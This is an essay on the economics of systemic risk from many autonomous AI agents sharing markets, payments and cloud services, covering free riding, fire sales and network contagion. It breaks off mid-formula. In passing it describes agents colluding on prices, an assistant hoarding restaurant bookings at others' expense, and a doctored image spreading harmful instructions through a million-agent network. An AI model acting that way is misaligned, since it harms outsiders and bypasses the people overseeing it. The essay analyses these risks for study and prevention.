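# Who pays for stability when many autonomous AI agents share markets and infrastructure

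## What the agents share, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as trades, payments or software commands, with limited human involvement. Its operator is the person or firm that deploys it and receives the gains. Banks, shops, software companies and private users now operate agents, and many of these agents trade in the same markets, pay through the same networks and run on the same rented computers. A failure that begins with a few agents can therefore harm people who never dealt with their operators. Economists have long studied this kind of problem in banking and pollution. Research on how it arises among AI agents is much newer and relies heavily on older records of automated trading.

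### Agents and operators

Most agents that companies are now adopting run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in reply to instructions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes such an agent as working in a loop. The model plans a step towards its task. Software around the model carries out the step, for example, by sending an order or searching a database, and feeds the result back to the model, which then plans the next step. A chatbot that answers once and stops has no loop, and the study does not count it as an agent.

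The operator leaves the choice of means to the agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the goal, which the human user sets, from the solution, which the agent finds. A company treasurer might tell an agent to keep spare cash safe and earning interest, and the agent then picks the funds, the sums and the moment. A developer trained the model, and one or more deployers adapted it to the job before the user (in most cases the operator) set it to work. Reed and colleagues also include the recipient, who is affected by the agent's action but had no part in producing it. No party knows everything about the model and its use. The developer knows the model's weak points but not what each operator uses it for, and operators often don't know those weak points.

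Agents differ a good deal in how much freedom they have. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade autonomy in steps, from a system that can carry out a single automated task to one entirely outside its owner's control. This scale can include software far older than language models, which is necessary because the evidence on agents in markets comes from several kinds of program.

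A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions that a programmer wrote out in full, such as selling 1,000 shares whenever the price drops 2% within a minute. Anyone with the code can work out what it will do next, but not how a hundred such programs will affect one another. A learning algorithm is instead given a target, usually a number such as profit, and learns by trial and error how to reach it. One that sets petrol prices may try a higher price, record the takings and adjust. A language-model agent is given its goal in ordinary words and can do very different tasks. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, caution economists against treating such agents as textbook decision-makers. A designer's statement of a goal leaves gaps, much as a contract does, so an agent may optimise well for something nobody intended.

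The programs in past market crashes mostly followed fixed rules, while much of the research on automated pricing is about learning algorithms. Findings about either kind of program also apply to language-model agents if the problem came from speed, debt or a common price, since these affect any program, but they are less certain to apply if it came from how the program makes decisions.

In mid-2026, agents from different firms still rarely dealt with each other directly. Reid and colleagues, who consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, found mostly in-house assistants and narrow customer-service agents, few of them designed to connect to other agents. Payment is further along. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to let an agent complete purchases through Mastercard's Agent Pay. But even without a direct link, two agents can affect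 each other through a price, a payment queue or a server that both use.

### Markets, payments and rented computers

Stock exchanges and many other markets match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. Suppose the offers to buy a stock are for 500 shares at $10.00, 500 at $9.90 and 1,000 at $9.50. Someone who sells 500 shares gets $10.00 for each, but someone who sells 2,000 at once uses up all the offers and gets only $9.50 for each of the last 1,000. Liquidity is the ease with which people can trade in quantity without moving the price much, and here it consists only of offers that their owners can cancel. If trading agents withdraw half of them in a fraction of a second, someone selling 2,000 shares uses up the remaining offers and has to sell the rest at whatever lower price anyone will bid.

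Debt turns a falling price into further sales. Suppose a trader buys $100 worth of shares with $20 of her own and $80 borrowed from a broker, who requires her stake to stay above 15% of the shares' value. If the price drops by a tenth, the shares are worth $90, she still owes $80, and her $10 stake is about 11% of their value. The broker issues a margin call, a demand for more cash. If she has none, she must sell about $23 worth of shares, roughly a quarter of what she holds, to repay debt. Her sale uses up offers to buy in the order book and lowers the price for every other trader with borrowed money, some of whom now face margin calls of their own. Economists call this spiral a fire sale. An agent managing the account may sell within milliseconds of the call, whereas a person might spend the afternoon finding the cash.

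Payment systems move money between accounts at different banks. The paying bank sends an instruction, the network checks it and passes it on, and the banks settle what they owe each other, often through accounts at the central bank. Firms commonly rely on incoming payments to cover outgoing ones, so one stuck payment can delay several others. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes a cautious arrangement in which a bank lets agents prepare instructions and watch for exceptions but does not let an outside agent sign a transaction. It also cites a 2024 warning from the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates financial regulators, that AI could deepen firms' dependence on outside suppliers and make markets move together.

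Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and network connections from large data centres. An agent often depends on them both for the software its operator runs and for the language model, which answers requests from many operators at once. Two competing firms may share a data centre and a model without either knowing it.

### Stability and its costs

Systemic stability is the ability of a whole market or service to keep working after a shock. A city's road network is stable in this sense if closing one bridge delays drivers but strands nobody. Systemic risk is the risk that failure spreads, or strikes many participants at once, so that the whole system stops working properly. If every heater in a block of flats draws on one ageing cable, a freezing evening can cut the power to every tenant, including one whose heater was off. The term comes from finance, and Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov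 (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, keep its original emphasis on the size of the consequences, even when the event is improbable.

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it and that the price does not reflect. Agents create externalities through ordinary business. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a single purchase order can change a rival's revenue, a manufacturer's cash and, if the item is safety-critical, the danger to workers, none of whom had a say in what the agent could buy. Economists would not treat all these effects alike, because a rival who loses a sale to a better offer has met ordinary competition, while a worker hurt by a bad part has borne a cost that the price left out.

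A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Street lighting, the usual example, serves residents who dodged the tax as well as those who paid it. Systemic stability is similar. A market that keeps working after a shock benefits careless traders as well as careful ones, and each can hope that someone else will pay to keep it stable.

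### How researchers pose the problem

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers, sorts failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may still get in each other's way (miscoordination). Agents with different goals may reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached (conflict). Agents that ought to compete may cooperate at others' expense (collusion). The survey also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely, including network effects, feedback between fast-adapting agents, and security vulnerabilities that arise only when agents interact.

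*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* mainly argues that getting each agent to do what its owner wants is not enough to make the group safe. Many of the risks it describes are collective-action problems, in which everyone would gain if all contributed to prevention, but each does better by leaving it to the rest. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect private actors to spend too little on prevention on their own. They base this on economic theory and have not measured a shortfall, and they acknowledge that most of the risks they list have yet to appear.

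*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the markets in which agents deal with one another as a "sandbox economy". It distinguishes such economies by whether somebody designed them or they simply grew, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside affect the human economy outside. In a permeable one, a crisis among agents can become a crisis for people who have no agents. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, think the present course leads to a vast, permeable agent economy that nobody planned. They suggest partial barriers, such as separate currencies for agents and automatic monitors that freeze malfunctioning agents, because a fully sealed economy would be useless.

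Permeability depends on everyone's choices together. An operator that walled off its own agents would lose business and barely reduce the danger while its rivals stayed connected. Tomašev and colleagues cannot tell how large that danger is from agent economies themselves, because these hardly exist yet. They argue by analogy with high-frequency trading, though they grant that its programs are far simpler than the agents they have in mind.

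### Three routes to collective harm

Many agents can react the same way to one shock. Suppose each of a thousand agents has a 1% chance on any day of misreading the news and selling everything. If their errors are independent, about ten sell on a typical day and the market absorbs the sales. If they all run on one model and read the same news, all of them sell on one day in a hundred and none sell on the rest. The average number of agents selling per day is the same in both cases, and no operator could tell the cases apart by testing its own agent. Hadfield and Koh state that in a large market, agents' mistakes leave prices undistorted only if the mistakes are independent and not biased in any direction.

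Monoculture, the dependence of many agents on the same model, data or provider, breaks that condition. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) shows mathematically that when a fleet of agents shares a model, the fleet's expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases) can't fall below a certain level, however many agents join. How far this applies to real markets depends on how similar the models are. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of costly models to power most agents. They note that newer developers have begun to produce strong models cheaply, but that leading models learn from much of the same data, so switching suppliers may add less variety than it seems to.

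A failure can also start with one agent and spread through debts, prices, messages or shared services, a process called contagion. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early language model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. It could answer about 96% of factual questions correctly at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite, with the loss accumulating over multiple rewrites. Newer models would probably lose less at each step. Deliberate attacks travel faster. The survey also describes work by Gu and colleagues on networks of up to a million agents, in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions to the whole network. The number of steps this took grew with the logarithm of the network's size, so going from a thousand agents to a million would only double it.

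Other harms fall on outsiders even when every agent works as intended. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later. The user gets what he asked for, but the restaurants and the other diners are worse off. Pricing programs harm customers in the same way, on a larger scale, when they settle on high prices without any instruction to collude.

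In a driving simulation from the same survey, the outsider at risk is a patient in an ambulance. One model had learned to make way by pulling to the right, as American rules require, and another by pulling to the left, as Indian rules require. Together they failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The design made a clash likely, so the results don't measure the risk on real roads. They show that variety among agents, which protects against them all making the same error, can cause trouble where everyone needs to follow one convention. Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* likewise states that agents that are safe individually are not guaranteed to be safe together.

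Real events tend to combine the routes, as the 2010 flash crash in the American stock market did. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, from Schneier on Security, opens with an invented disaster that also combines them. A cloud provider fails, and its customers' agents rush to rent servers elsewhere. The agents at the other providers mistake the rush for an attack and block newcomers. The failure spreads because many agents react alike, even though each is doing its job.

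### Who pays for what

The question of who pays for stability has three parts: who pays for prevention, who bears the loss when prevention fails, and who compensates the victims. Suppose the purchasing agents of fifty shops flood a payment network with repeated requests until it stops working. The shops could have prevented this by limiting their agents' requests, or the network could have bought spare capacity, but either measure would have cost somebody money. The shops bear part of the loss, but so does a nearby café that uses no agents and cannot take cards over lunch. The network's contracts may entitle its direct customers to a refund of fees, but possibly nobody is legally responsible for the café's lost trade.

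Prevention depends largely on who is able to act. A company that runs every agent in a system can test and correct the whole system, as Reid and colleagues observe. When agents from several companies interact, the necessary controls lie partly in shared rules, and on the open internet there may be no one in charge of them. According to Schneier on Security, most published advice on agent risks concerns threats to a single organisation because organisations will pay for protection against those, which leaves system-wide dangers to governments. Hammond and colleagues expect developers to build common infrastructure that makes agents more useful, such as communication standards, but to neglect infrastructure that mainly protects others, such as incident reporting.

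*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that those who deploy unchecked agents keep the immediate gains, while the costs of a fragile system fall on society at large or arrive later. That is probably too simple as a general rule, since an operator whose agent helps start a fire sale usually loses money in it too. The operator's share of the total loss is what matters, and it varies from case to case.

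Before a victim can be repaid, someone has to establish who was at fault. Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible sources of harm, including a flawed model, faulty input data, hacking by another agent, and misbehaviour that arises only when agents interact. Courts often ask whether a person failed to take reasonable care, and Hammond and colleagues note that if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, neither may be liable. Where several parties are liable, the doctrine of joint and several liability lets a victim recover the whole sum from any one of them. The café owner would still have to show which of the fifty shops' agents helped bring the network down.

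## Economic theory: why each operator spends too little on stability

If one of the fifty shops had limited how many requests its agent sent to the payment network, it would have borne the whole cost, while nearly all the benefit would have gone to others. This split lowers spending on prevention, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### The shortfall in numbers

Suppose n operators share a market and together spend £X million a year on safeguards, such as testing, spare capacity and staff to watch the agents. Let the expected loss from breakdowns (the average over good years and bad) be A/(1+X), where A is the expected loss if nobody spends anything. The first million then prevents far more loss than later millions. Each operator bears an equal share of the loss.

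The best outcome for society is the lowest total of spending and loss, X + A/(1+X). An extra pound of safeguards lowers the expected loss by A/(1+X)² pounds, so it is worth spending until that saving falls to £1, at 1+X = √A. An operator spending its own money gets only 1/n of the saving, so it stops sooner, at 1+X = √(A/n).

Let A be 10,000, so that a market without safeguards expects to lose £10 billion a year, and let there be 100 operators. Society should spend £99 million on safeguards, which reduces the expected loss to £100 million. If each operator considers only its own costs, they spend £9 million in total and expect to lose £1 billion. All of them would be better off if they spent £99 million in total, because each would pay about £1 million for safeguards and bear £1 million of losses, instead of paying £90,000 and bearing £10 million. But an operator that then dropped its safeguards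 would save £990,000 and add only about £10,000 to its own expected loss, because the other 99 would bear the rest of the damage. Economists call this free riding. The low-spending outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no operator can gain by changing its own spending alone.

With 10,000 operators, the first pound still prevents £10,000 of losses, but it saves the operator who spends it only £1. Each further pound saves its spender less than £1, so no operator spends anything and the expected loss across the market remains the full £10 billion.

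This calculation splits a fixed loss among more and more operators. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian instead assumes that each new operator adds its own potential loss, and the gap between voluntary spending and the best amount still widens. If each operator stands to lose £100 million, voluntary spending is £9 million with either 100 or 10,000 operators, while the best amount rises from £99 million to £999 million.

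Losses that fall on outsiders widen the gap further. If three quarters of the damage hits people like the café owner, the 100 operators spend only £4 million and the expected loss doubles to £2,000 million. The operators bear £500 million of that, half of what they bore when the whole loss was theirs, so they are better off even though the market has become more dangerous.

| Who decides (figures in £ million a year) | Spent on safeguards | Expected loss | Total cost |
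|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 99 | 100 | 199 |
| 100 operators, each for itself | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| 10,000 operators, each for itself | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 operators, three quarters of the loss on outsiders | 4 | 2,000 | 2,004 |

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Some safeguards depend more than others on everyone's combined spending. Varian illustrates three cases with a city's defences. The strength of a single wall may depend on the builders' combined work (total effort) or on the height of its lowest point (weakest link). If the city has several walls, only the highest one may matter (best shot).

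Cash reserves that let agents avoid selling in a falling market are close to the total-effort case, since each reserve reduces the selling a little. When operators have different stakes, the one that gains most per pound spent pays for everything, and the others free ride on it. An operator that visibly commits first to spending nothing can make this worse, because it may leave the spending to one that values stability less and so spends less.

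When an attacker can enter a shared network through its least protected agent, security is a weakest-link problem, and operators can have enough incentive to spend what is best for society. In the example with 100 operators, suppose the loss depends only on the smallest amount that any operator spends. If all of them spend £9 million, one that cuts back to £8 million saves £1 million but raises its own expected loss by £1.1 million. Spending £9 million each is also best for society. This outcome is expensive, at £900 million in total, and fragile, because if the others spend only £3 million, no operator gains by spending more. Varian expects identical parties to settle on the best of these outcomes. With unequal parties, the one with the least to gain per pound sets the level for all, and that level is likely to fall as more operators join. Operators also spend too little when outsiders bear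 some of the losses. If outsiders bear three quarters of the damage, the most that each operator will spend falls from £9 million to £4 million.

Finding a flaw in a model that everyone uses is a best-shot problem, since one good team that publishes a fix protects all its rivals. A single operator does the work while the rest wait. In the example, that operator spends £9 million, although £99 million would be best for society. Backup systems can create a similar temptation, since each person responsible can count on another to catch a mistake. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding backups can make a system less reliable for this reason. If a bank has two employees approve each payment an agent prepares, the payments may therefore get less scrutiny than they would from one.

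Experiments with people support the ranking. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), participants contributed in turn. Free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best shot, as theory predicts. But Harrison and Hirshleifer also note that people generally free ride far less than the standard theory implies. The £9 million figure may therefore be too pessimistic, though a firm that answers to shareholders could well behave more as the theory predicts than laboratory volunteers do.

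### When other people's carelessness makes care pointless

An operator can do less because others do more, as in the total-effort case, or because others do little. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) begins with the example of airlines, where a carrier that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from a carrier that does not.

Suppose eleven operators have connected their agents. Without safeguards, an operator has a 20% chance each year that an attacker takes over its agent and ruins the operator, at a cost of £100 million. It also has a 10% chance of passing a ruinous attack on to each partner. Safeguards cost £10 million and stop direct attacks, but not attacks that arrive through a partner's agent.

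If all ten of an operator's partners have safeguards, buying its own reduces its expected loss by £20 million, which is more than they cost, so it buys them. If none of its partners have safeguards, it has only about a 35% chance (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times) of avoiding ruin caused by one of them. Its own safeguards help only in those cases, so they are worth about £7 million, which is less than they cost, and it doesn't buy them. In both situations, no operator gains by changing its choice alone, but when no one has safeguards, each operator has a 72% chance of ruin. Kunreuther and Heal find that either everyone invests or no one does for a wide range of costs and risks.

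Requiring a few members to buy safeguards can move the whole group from one outcome to the other. If a regulator makes four of the eleven buy, each of the remaining seven has six unprotected partners. Safeguards are then worth £10.6 million to each of the seven, so they all buy voluntarily. If the regulator makes only three buy, safeguards are worth £9.6 million to each of the others, and none of them buys. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) works out when such tipping occurs among parties that differ from one another, where one party's switch can set off the next.

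### Why forced sales harm others at market prices

Fire sales are a harder case, because everyone trades willingly at the going price. When a large seller pushes down the price of a share, other sellers lose what buyers gain, and economists do not usually count this effect as an externality.

Jeremy Stein, then a governor of the US central bank, explained when a forced sale justifies regulation in his 2013 speech *The Fire-Sales Problem and Securities Financing Transactions*. In his first example, an airline buys a Boeing 737 with borrowed money, runs into trouble in an industry slump and has to sell the plane at half price to an investment firm, which later resells it at a 60% profit. The airline chose to borrow and bore most of the cost, so there is no need for regulation. The case for regulation is stronger when a hedge fund has to sell a security that other funds have pledged as collateral.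 The sale can start a spiral of margin calls among those funds, which the first fund had no reason to consider when it decided how much to borrow.

The trader who bought $100 worth of shares with $80 of debt got a margin call when they fell to $90. A more cautious trader who holds the same shares with $76 of debt avoids a margin call at that price, because her stake is $14, or 15.6% of the shares' value, just above the broker's minimum of 15%. But if the first trader's forced sale pushes the price to $89, her stake falls to 14.6% and she has to sell as well.

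Careful lenders don't prevent this. Stein points out that a lender can protect itself almost completely by lending overnight and for less than the collateral is worth, because it can then force a sale and end the loan. This suits both lender and borrower but shifts the risk to everyone else who holds the asset.

*Inefficient Credit Booms* (Lorenzoni, 2007) derives the resulting excess of borrowing from contracts that are each sensible for the parties who sign them. *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions* (Dávila and Korinek, 2016) separates two effects of a falling price. The fall can tighten other borrowers' limits, as it did for the cautious trader, and this generally leads to too much borrowing. It also moves money from sellers to buyers, which can lead to too much borrowing or too little if the sellers need the money more and could not insure themselves beforehand.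 A price crash alone does not prove that anyone borrowed too much, because even a severe fire sale can be efficient when there is full insurance and borrowing limits do not depend on prices. For agents that trade with borrowed money, the case for intervention is strongest where many have pledged the same assets.

### Pigou's charge and Coase's bargain

Early in the twentieth century, the British economist Arthur Pigou described the general problem in *The Economics of Welfare* as a gap between the private and social returns on an activity. People pursue the private return, so they do too much that harms others and too little that protects them. Pigou proposed closing the gap with a tax or a subsidy. In the example with 100 operators, an operator that neglects its safeguards bears 1p of every pound of resulting damage, and a tax would charge it the other 99p.

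Varian shows that when stability depends on total effort, a regulator need only charge the operator that can prevent failures at the lowest cost. If that operator must pay a fine equal to everyone else's losses whenever the system fails, it bears the whole £10 billion loss and so spends the full £99 million. For this to work, the regulator has to know who that operator is and how much harm a failure does, and the operator has to be rich enough to pay. Giving the fine to the victims as compensation can also weaken their incentive to protect themselves, because they expect to be repaid in full.

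Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) challenged the assumption that whoever causes the harm should pay. His standard example was a factory whose smoke bothers its neighbours. Stopping the smoke harms the factory, and the neighbours may be able to avoid the damage more cheaply. If the two sides can bargain, they have reason to find the cheapest solution themselves.

Suppose an operator's agent slows a shop's checkout and costs the shop £500 a week, and limiting the agent would cost the operator £200. If the law gives the shop a right to compensation, the operator limits the agent rather than pay £500. If the law lets the operator carry on, the shop can offer it £300 to limit the agent. The agent is limited in both cases, but the operator pays in the first and the shop pays in the second. Economists call this general idea the Coase theorem. In *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?*,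 a history of the theorem's origins, Medema (2021) explains that it depends on bargains costing nothing to make and enforce.

### Whether agents can bargain the problem away

AI agents could bring that world closer. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, expects agents to greatly reduce the cost of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. An agent can run many negotiations at once and continue long after a person would have given up. The chapter draws on Coase's earlier work about why firms exist and does not claim that bargaining will cure externalities. A reader might still infer that if two parties can make a deal at almost no cost, a hundred operators could quickly agree on safeguards.

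Agents might also make promises that people cannot. Hadfield and Koh describe programs that read each other's code before they act. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does, a program can be written to cooperate only if the other program will cooperate in return. Mutual cooperation then becomes stable even if the two meet only once. An operator could likewise deploy an agent that commits the operator to spending £990,000 on safeguards if the other 99 operators make the same commitment.

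Getting all 100 operators to join is difficult. If 99 go ahead, they spend about £98.5 million, and each pays roughly £2 million in safeguards and losses. The one that stayed out pays nothing for safeguards and bears £1 million of losses, so every operator would prefer to be the one outside. The 99 could make the deal lapse unless everyone joins, and a commitment in code makes that threat believable. Each operator then compares £2 million with the deal to £10 million without it, and should join. But a single refusal cancels the deal. If each operator is 99% likely to sign, all 100 sign only about 37% of the time, and 10,000 operators would practically never all sign.

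An operator can also use its veto to demand payment for signing. Even when negotiation is easy, operators still have reasons to hold out or to understate what safety is worth to them. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold information to get better prices. Hadfield and Koh warn that people may choose agents that are hard to satisfy in order to win concessions, causing worthwhile deals to collapse.

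Operators also can't bargain with victims like the café owner, who don't know that an outage is coming or whose agents will cause it. This matters less when operators bear more of the losses themselves. If outsiders bear three quarters of the losses, a complete agreement among the operators would still raise spending from £4 million to £49 million and cut the expected loss from £2,000 million to £200 million. That is about 97% of the largest possible saving to society, so in this example holdouts among the operators matter more than the victims' absence from the bargaining. But if operators bear almost none of the losses, even a perfect agreement among them would prevent little.

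Cheap transactions can create externalities as well. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applicants whose agents write tailored letters at no cost and overwhelm employers with applications. They also expect it to become harder to tell when one party is posing as many, which would let an operator sign a deal under one name and break it under another.

Organised markets might remove externalities that private bargains cannot. Kilenthong and Townsend (2021), in *A Market-Based Solution for Fire Sales and Other Pecuniary Externalities*, propose exchanges in which traders choose in advance the price at which they want to trade later, and buy or sell the rights to do so. A trader whose borrowing would worsen a fire sale then pays for that effect beforehand. In theory this removes the externality completely, but somebody would have to set up the rights and stop traders from selling elsewhere,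 which is much of the work that Pigou's charge would require. Agents may help there too, since automatic payment makes small charges practical, such as a fee for each website visit.

### When the shortfall is smaller

Each operator has more to lose from a breakdown when there are a few large ones than when there are many small ones. In the example, four equal operators would together spend £49 million and expect to lose £200 million, which is close to the best result. One large operator that bears a quarter of the loss would spend the same £49 million by itself. The others would free ride, bearing £150 million of the expected losses and paying nothing towards prevention.

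Size helps less reliably with fire sales. A large firm knows that its own sales lower the price, which gives it a reason to borrow less or hold more cash. But if it is a buyer in the next crash, it profits from low prices. Eisenbach and Phelan (2018), in *Cournot Fire Sales*, find that large firms can behave better or worse than small ones depending on the cause of the forced sales. In their model of banks that face sudden demands for cash, if crises are rare enough, large banks hold even less cash than small competitors would. In their model of firms that borrow to invest, large firms can be too cautious.

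A platform that bears the losses can replace an agreement. If one payment network had to cover everything its customers and their neighbours lose in an outage, it would spend the full £99 million and recover the money through fees, without having to negotiate. It has much less reason to spend if its contracts limit its liability to a refund of fees, even though it may be the only party able to limit every agent's requests.

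Safeguards may also partly pay for themselves. Suppose each pound that an operator spends on testing saves it 75p by preventing mistakes that would have hurt only itself. Each pound of safeguards then costs it a net 25p, and the 100 operators spend £19 million instead of £9 million, which halves the expected loss to £500 million. They still spend only about a tenth of what would now be best for society. Some precautions also hurt other operators. An agent that sells at the first sign of trouble protects its operator, as Stein's overnight lender protects itself, but leaves slower sellers with a lower price.

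## Network models: how failures spread and why similar agents fail together

The free-riding calculations started with a total loss and divided it among the operators. Network models show how that loss arises, including which firms fail after the first, how much each loses, and how much of the total falls on the operator whose agent made the mistake. They give exact conditions under which a failure spreads, but not the probability that those conditions will arise, because that depends on shocks and behaviour that nobody has yet measured among AI agents.

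### Contagion through debts

When firms owe each other money, each one's ability to pay depends on whether the others pay it. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to settle all the debts together. An online textbook chapter, *Clearing Payment Vector*, lists their three rules. No firm pays out more than it has. A firm's owners get nothing until it has paid its creditors in full. A firm that can't pay in full gives every creditor the same fraction of what it owes them.

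Suppose three firms use agents to manage their payments. Firm A owes £60 million to B and £40 million to C, B owes £60 million to C, and C owes £90 million to A. A's agent then sends all £20 million of A's cash to a fraudster.

To find out who can still pay, we first assume that C pays A in full. A then has £90 million to cover £100 million of debt, so it pays 90p in the pound, which gives B £54 million and C £36 million. With its own £4 million of cash, B has £58 million. It owes C £60 million, so it fails too and pays C the £58 million. C receives £94 million in total, which covers its £90 million debt to A, so the assumption was right and the calculation ends. If C had fallen short, A would have received less, and we would have had to recalculate the payments. Eisenberg and Noe prove that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one.

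| £ million | Own cash | Due from the others | Owes | Left for owners before the fraud | Left for owners after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 20 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Firm B | 4 | 60 | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| Firm C | 0 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 4 |

A's owners lose £10 million, B's lose £4 million and C's lose £6 million. A bears only half the cost of its agent's mistake, and B fails although its agent did nothing wrong. Contagion in this example only divides up the original £20 million loss, but real failures usually increase the total, because a firm that needs cash urgently has to sell assets or give up projects for less than they are worth.

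### Why dense links absorb small shocks and spread large ones

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) examines which pattern of debts between banks is safest. Each bank in the model must pay outside creditors, such as depositors, staff and the tax office, before it pays other banks. Its spare cash is what remains after it pays the outside creditors. The paper compares a ring, where each bank owes money to only one other bank, with a complete network, where each bank owes the same amount to every other bank.

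Suppose ten firms each have £2 million of spare cash and large debts to one another. If one of them loses £15 million, it covers £2 million itself and leaves its creditors £13 million short. In the complete network, nine creditors lose about £1.4 million each, which their spare cash covers. In the ring, one creditor loses the whole £13 million, fails, and leaves its own creditor £11 million short. The losses continue around the ring until seven firms have failed, including the first.

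A loss of £25 million is more than the ten firms' combined spare cash of £20 million. In the complete network, every creditor now loses more than it can afford, and all ten firms fail. Five would have survived if the firms had formed two separate groups with no debts between them. But with separate groups, the £15 million loss would have caused five firms to fail instead of one.

| Pattern of debts among ten firms | Failures after a £15 million loss | Failures after a £25 million loss |
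|---|---|---|
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Complete network | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, complete within each | 5 | 5 |

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, when banks' debts to one another are large enough, the stability of a network depends on whether a shock is smaller or larger than the banks' total spare cash. If the shock is smaller, the complete network is the most stable and the ring is the least. If it is larger, both are the least stable, and networks with weakly linked parts do better. This confirmed a conjecture by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who had described highly connected financial networks as "robust-yet-fragile".

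Splitting the network into two groups shifts more of the loss to outside creditors. After the £25 million shock, the complete network's ten firms absorb £20 million and outside creditors lose £5 million. With two groups, only the five firms in the affected group absorb losses, so outside creditors lose £15 million. A barrier between groups of agents, like those that Tomašev and colleagues suggest, could therefore protect operators in one group partly at the expense of staff and depositors in the group that takes the shock. In this model the barrier is still worth having after a large shock because it prevents some failures, and each failure also destroys the future value of the firm's projects.

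The turning point also falls when several firms suffer losses at once. If four of the ten are hit, a loss of £5 million each is enough to reach it. A flaw in a model that several firms share may cause losses at all of them on the same day.

### When firms hold the same assets

Firms can cause each other to fail even when neither owes the other money. If two funds hold the same shares, a forced sale by one reduces the value of the other's holdings, as in the fire sales that Stein described. Sensible investment advice makes such overlaps more likely, because investors who follow it spread their money across the same broad range of assets.

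Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, studied the conflict between the mix of assets that makes each bank safest and the mix that makes the whole system safest. In a small example of how this conflict arises, there are two assets. Each independently has an 8% chance of losing 30% of its value this year and a 2% chance of losing 60%. A fund fails if it loses more than a quarter of its money.

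If two funds each put all their money into a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and there is a 1% chance that both fail. If both funds instead split their money evenly between the two assets, each fails only when one asset falls by 60% or both fall by at least 30%, which has a 4.6% chance of happening. Each fund has more than halved its own risk, but the two now always fail together, so the chance that both fail has risen from 1% to 4.6%.

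Diversified funds fail less often overall, so if a double failure costs exactly twice as much as a single one, diversification is better for everybody. In this example, it becomes worse for society only if a double failure costs more than five times as much. That is possible in finance, since the firms that would normally buy a failed rival's assets may have failed too. A regulator who wanted the funds to differ would then have to make each of them accept about twice the risk of failure, which no fund would choose for itself.

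### Cascades that feed themselves

Agents that sell because the price has fallen push it down further. If every 1% fall triggers enough selling to cause another 0.5% fall, an initial drop of 2% grows to 4% before it stops (2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on). If every 1% fall causes a further fall of k%, the initial drop is multiplied by 1/(1−k). With k at 0.8, the 2% drop becomes 10%, and with k at 0.95, it becomes 40%. Once k reaches 1, the selling does not stop on its own.

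*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* applies this idea to failures of any kind by modeling them as a Hawkes process, a random process in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. With several types of agent, whether a cascade dies out depends on a table of how many failures of each type one failure causes. It dies out if the table's spectral radius, the factor by which failures eventually multiply from one round to the next, is below 1.

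Suppose the failure of a trading or payment agent causes, on average, 0.5 further failures among agents of the same kind and 0.6 among agents of the other kind. An operator that studied only trading agents would expect a cascade to stop after an average of two failures, counting the first. In the combined system, each failure causes an average of 1.1 others, so the cascade grows.

The monograph adds two ways agents can fail together without sharing a model. If they copy one another more under stress, the copying becomes a shared cause of error. A compromised agent may also persuade its peers to act badly, and then cutting the technical links between them no longer contains the damage. It also proves that when each operator decides alone how much prevention to undertake, the shortfall grows with how far their failures spread.

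Its most striking claim is that monitoring cannot reduce the risk of irreversible harm, so only prevention helps. This follows from an assumption that no review can catch an irreversible action in time. A bank can avoid the problem by holding large payments for an hour before releasing them, which makes them reversible. The monograph, by two Federal Reserve researchers, describes its numbers as illustrative and leaves matching the model to real data as an open problem.

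### The monoculture floor

A simple formula measures the danger from similar agents. Suppose n agents trade, and each agent's trade varies around its usual level with standard deviation σ (a measure of its typical swing). Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' trades, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they move in step.

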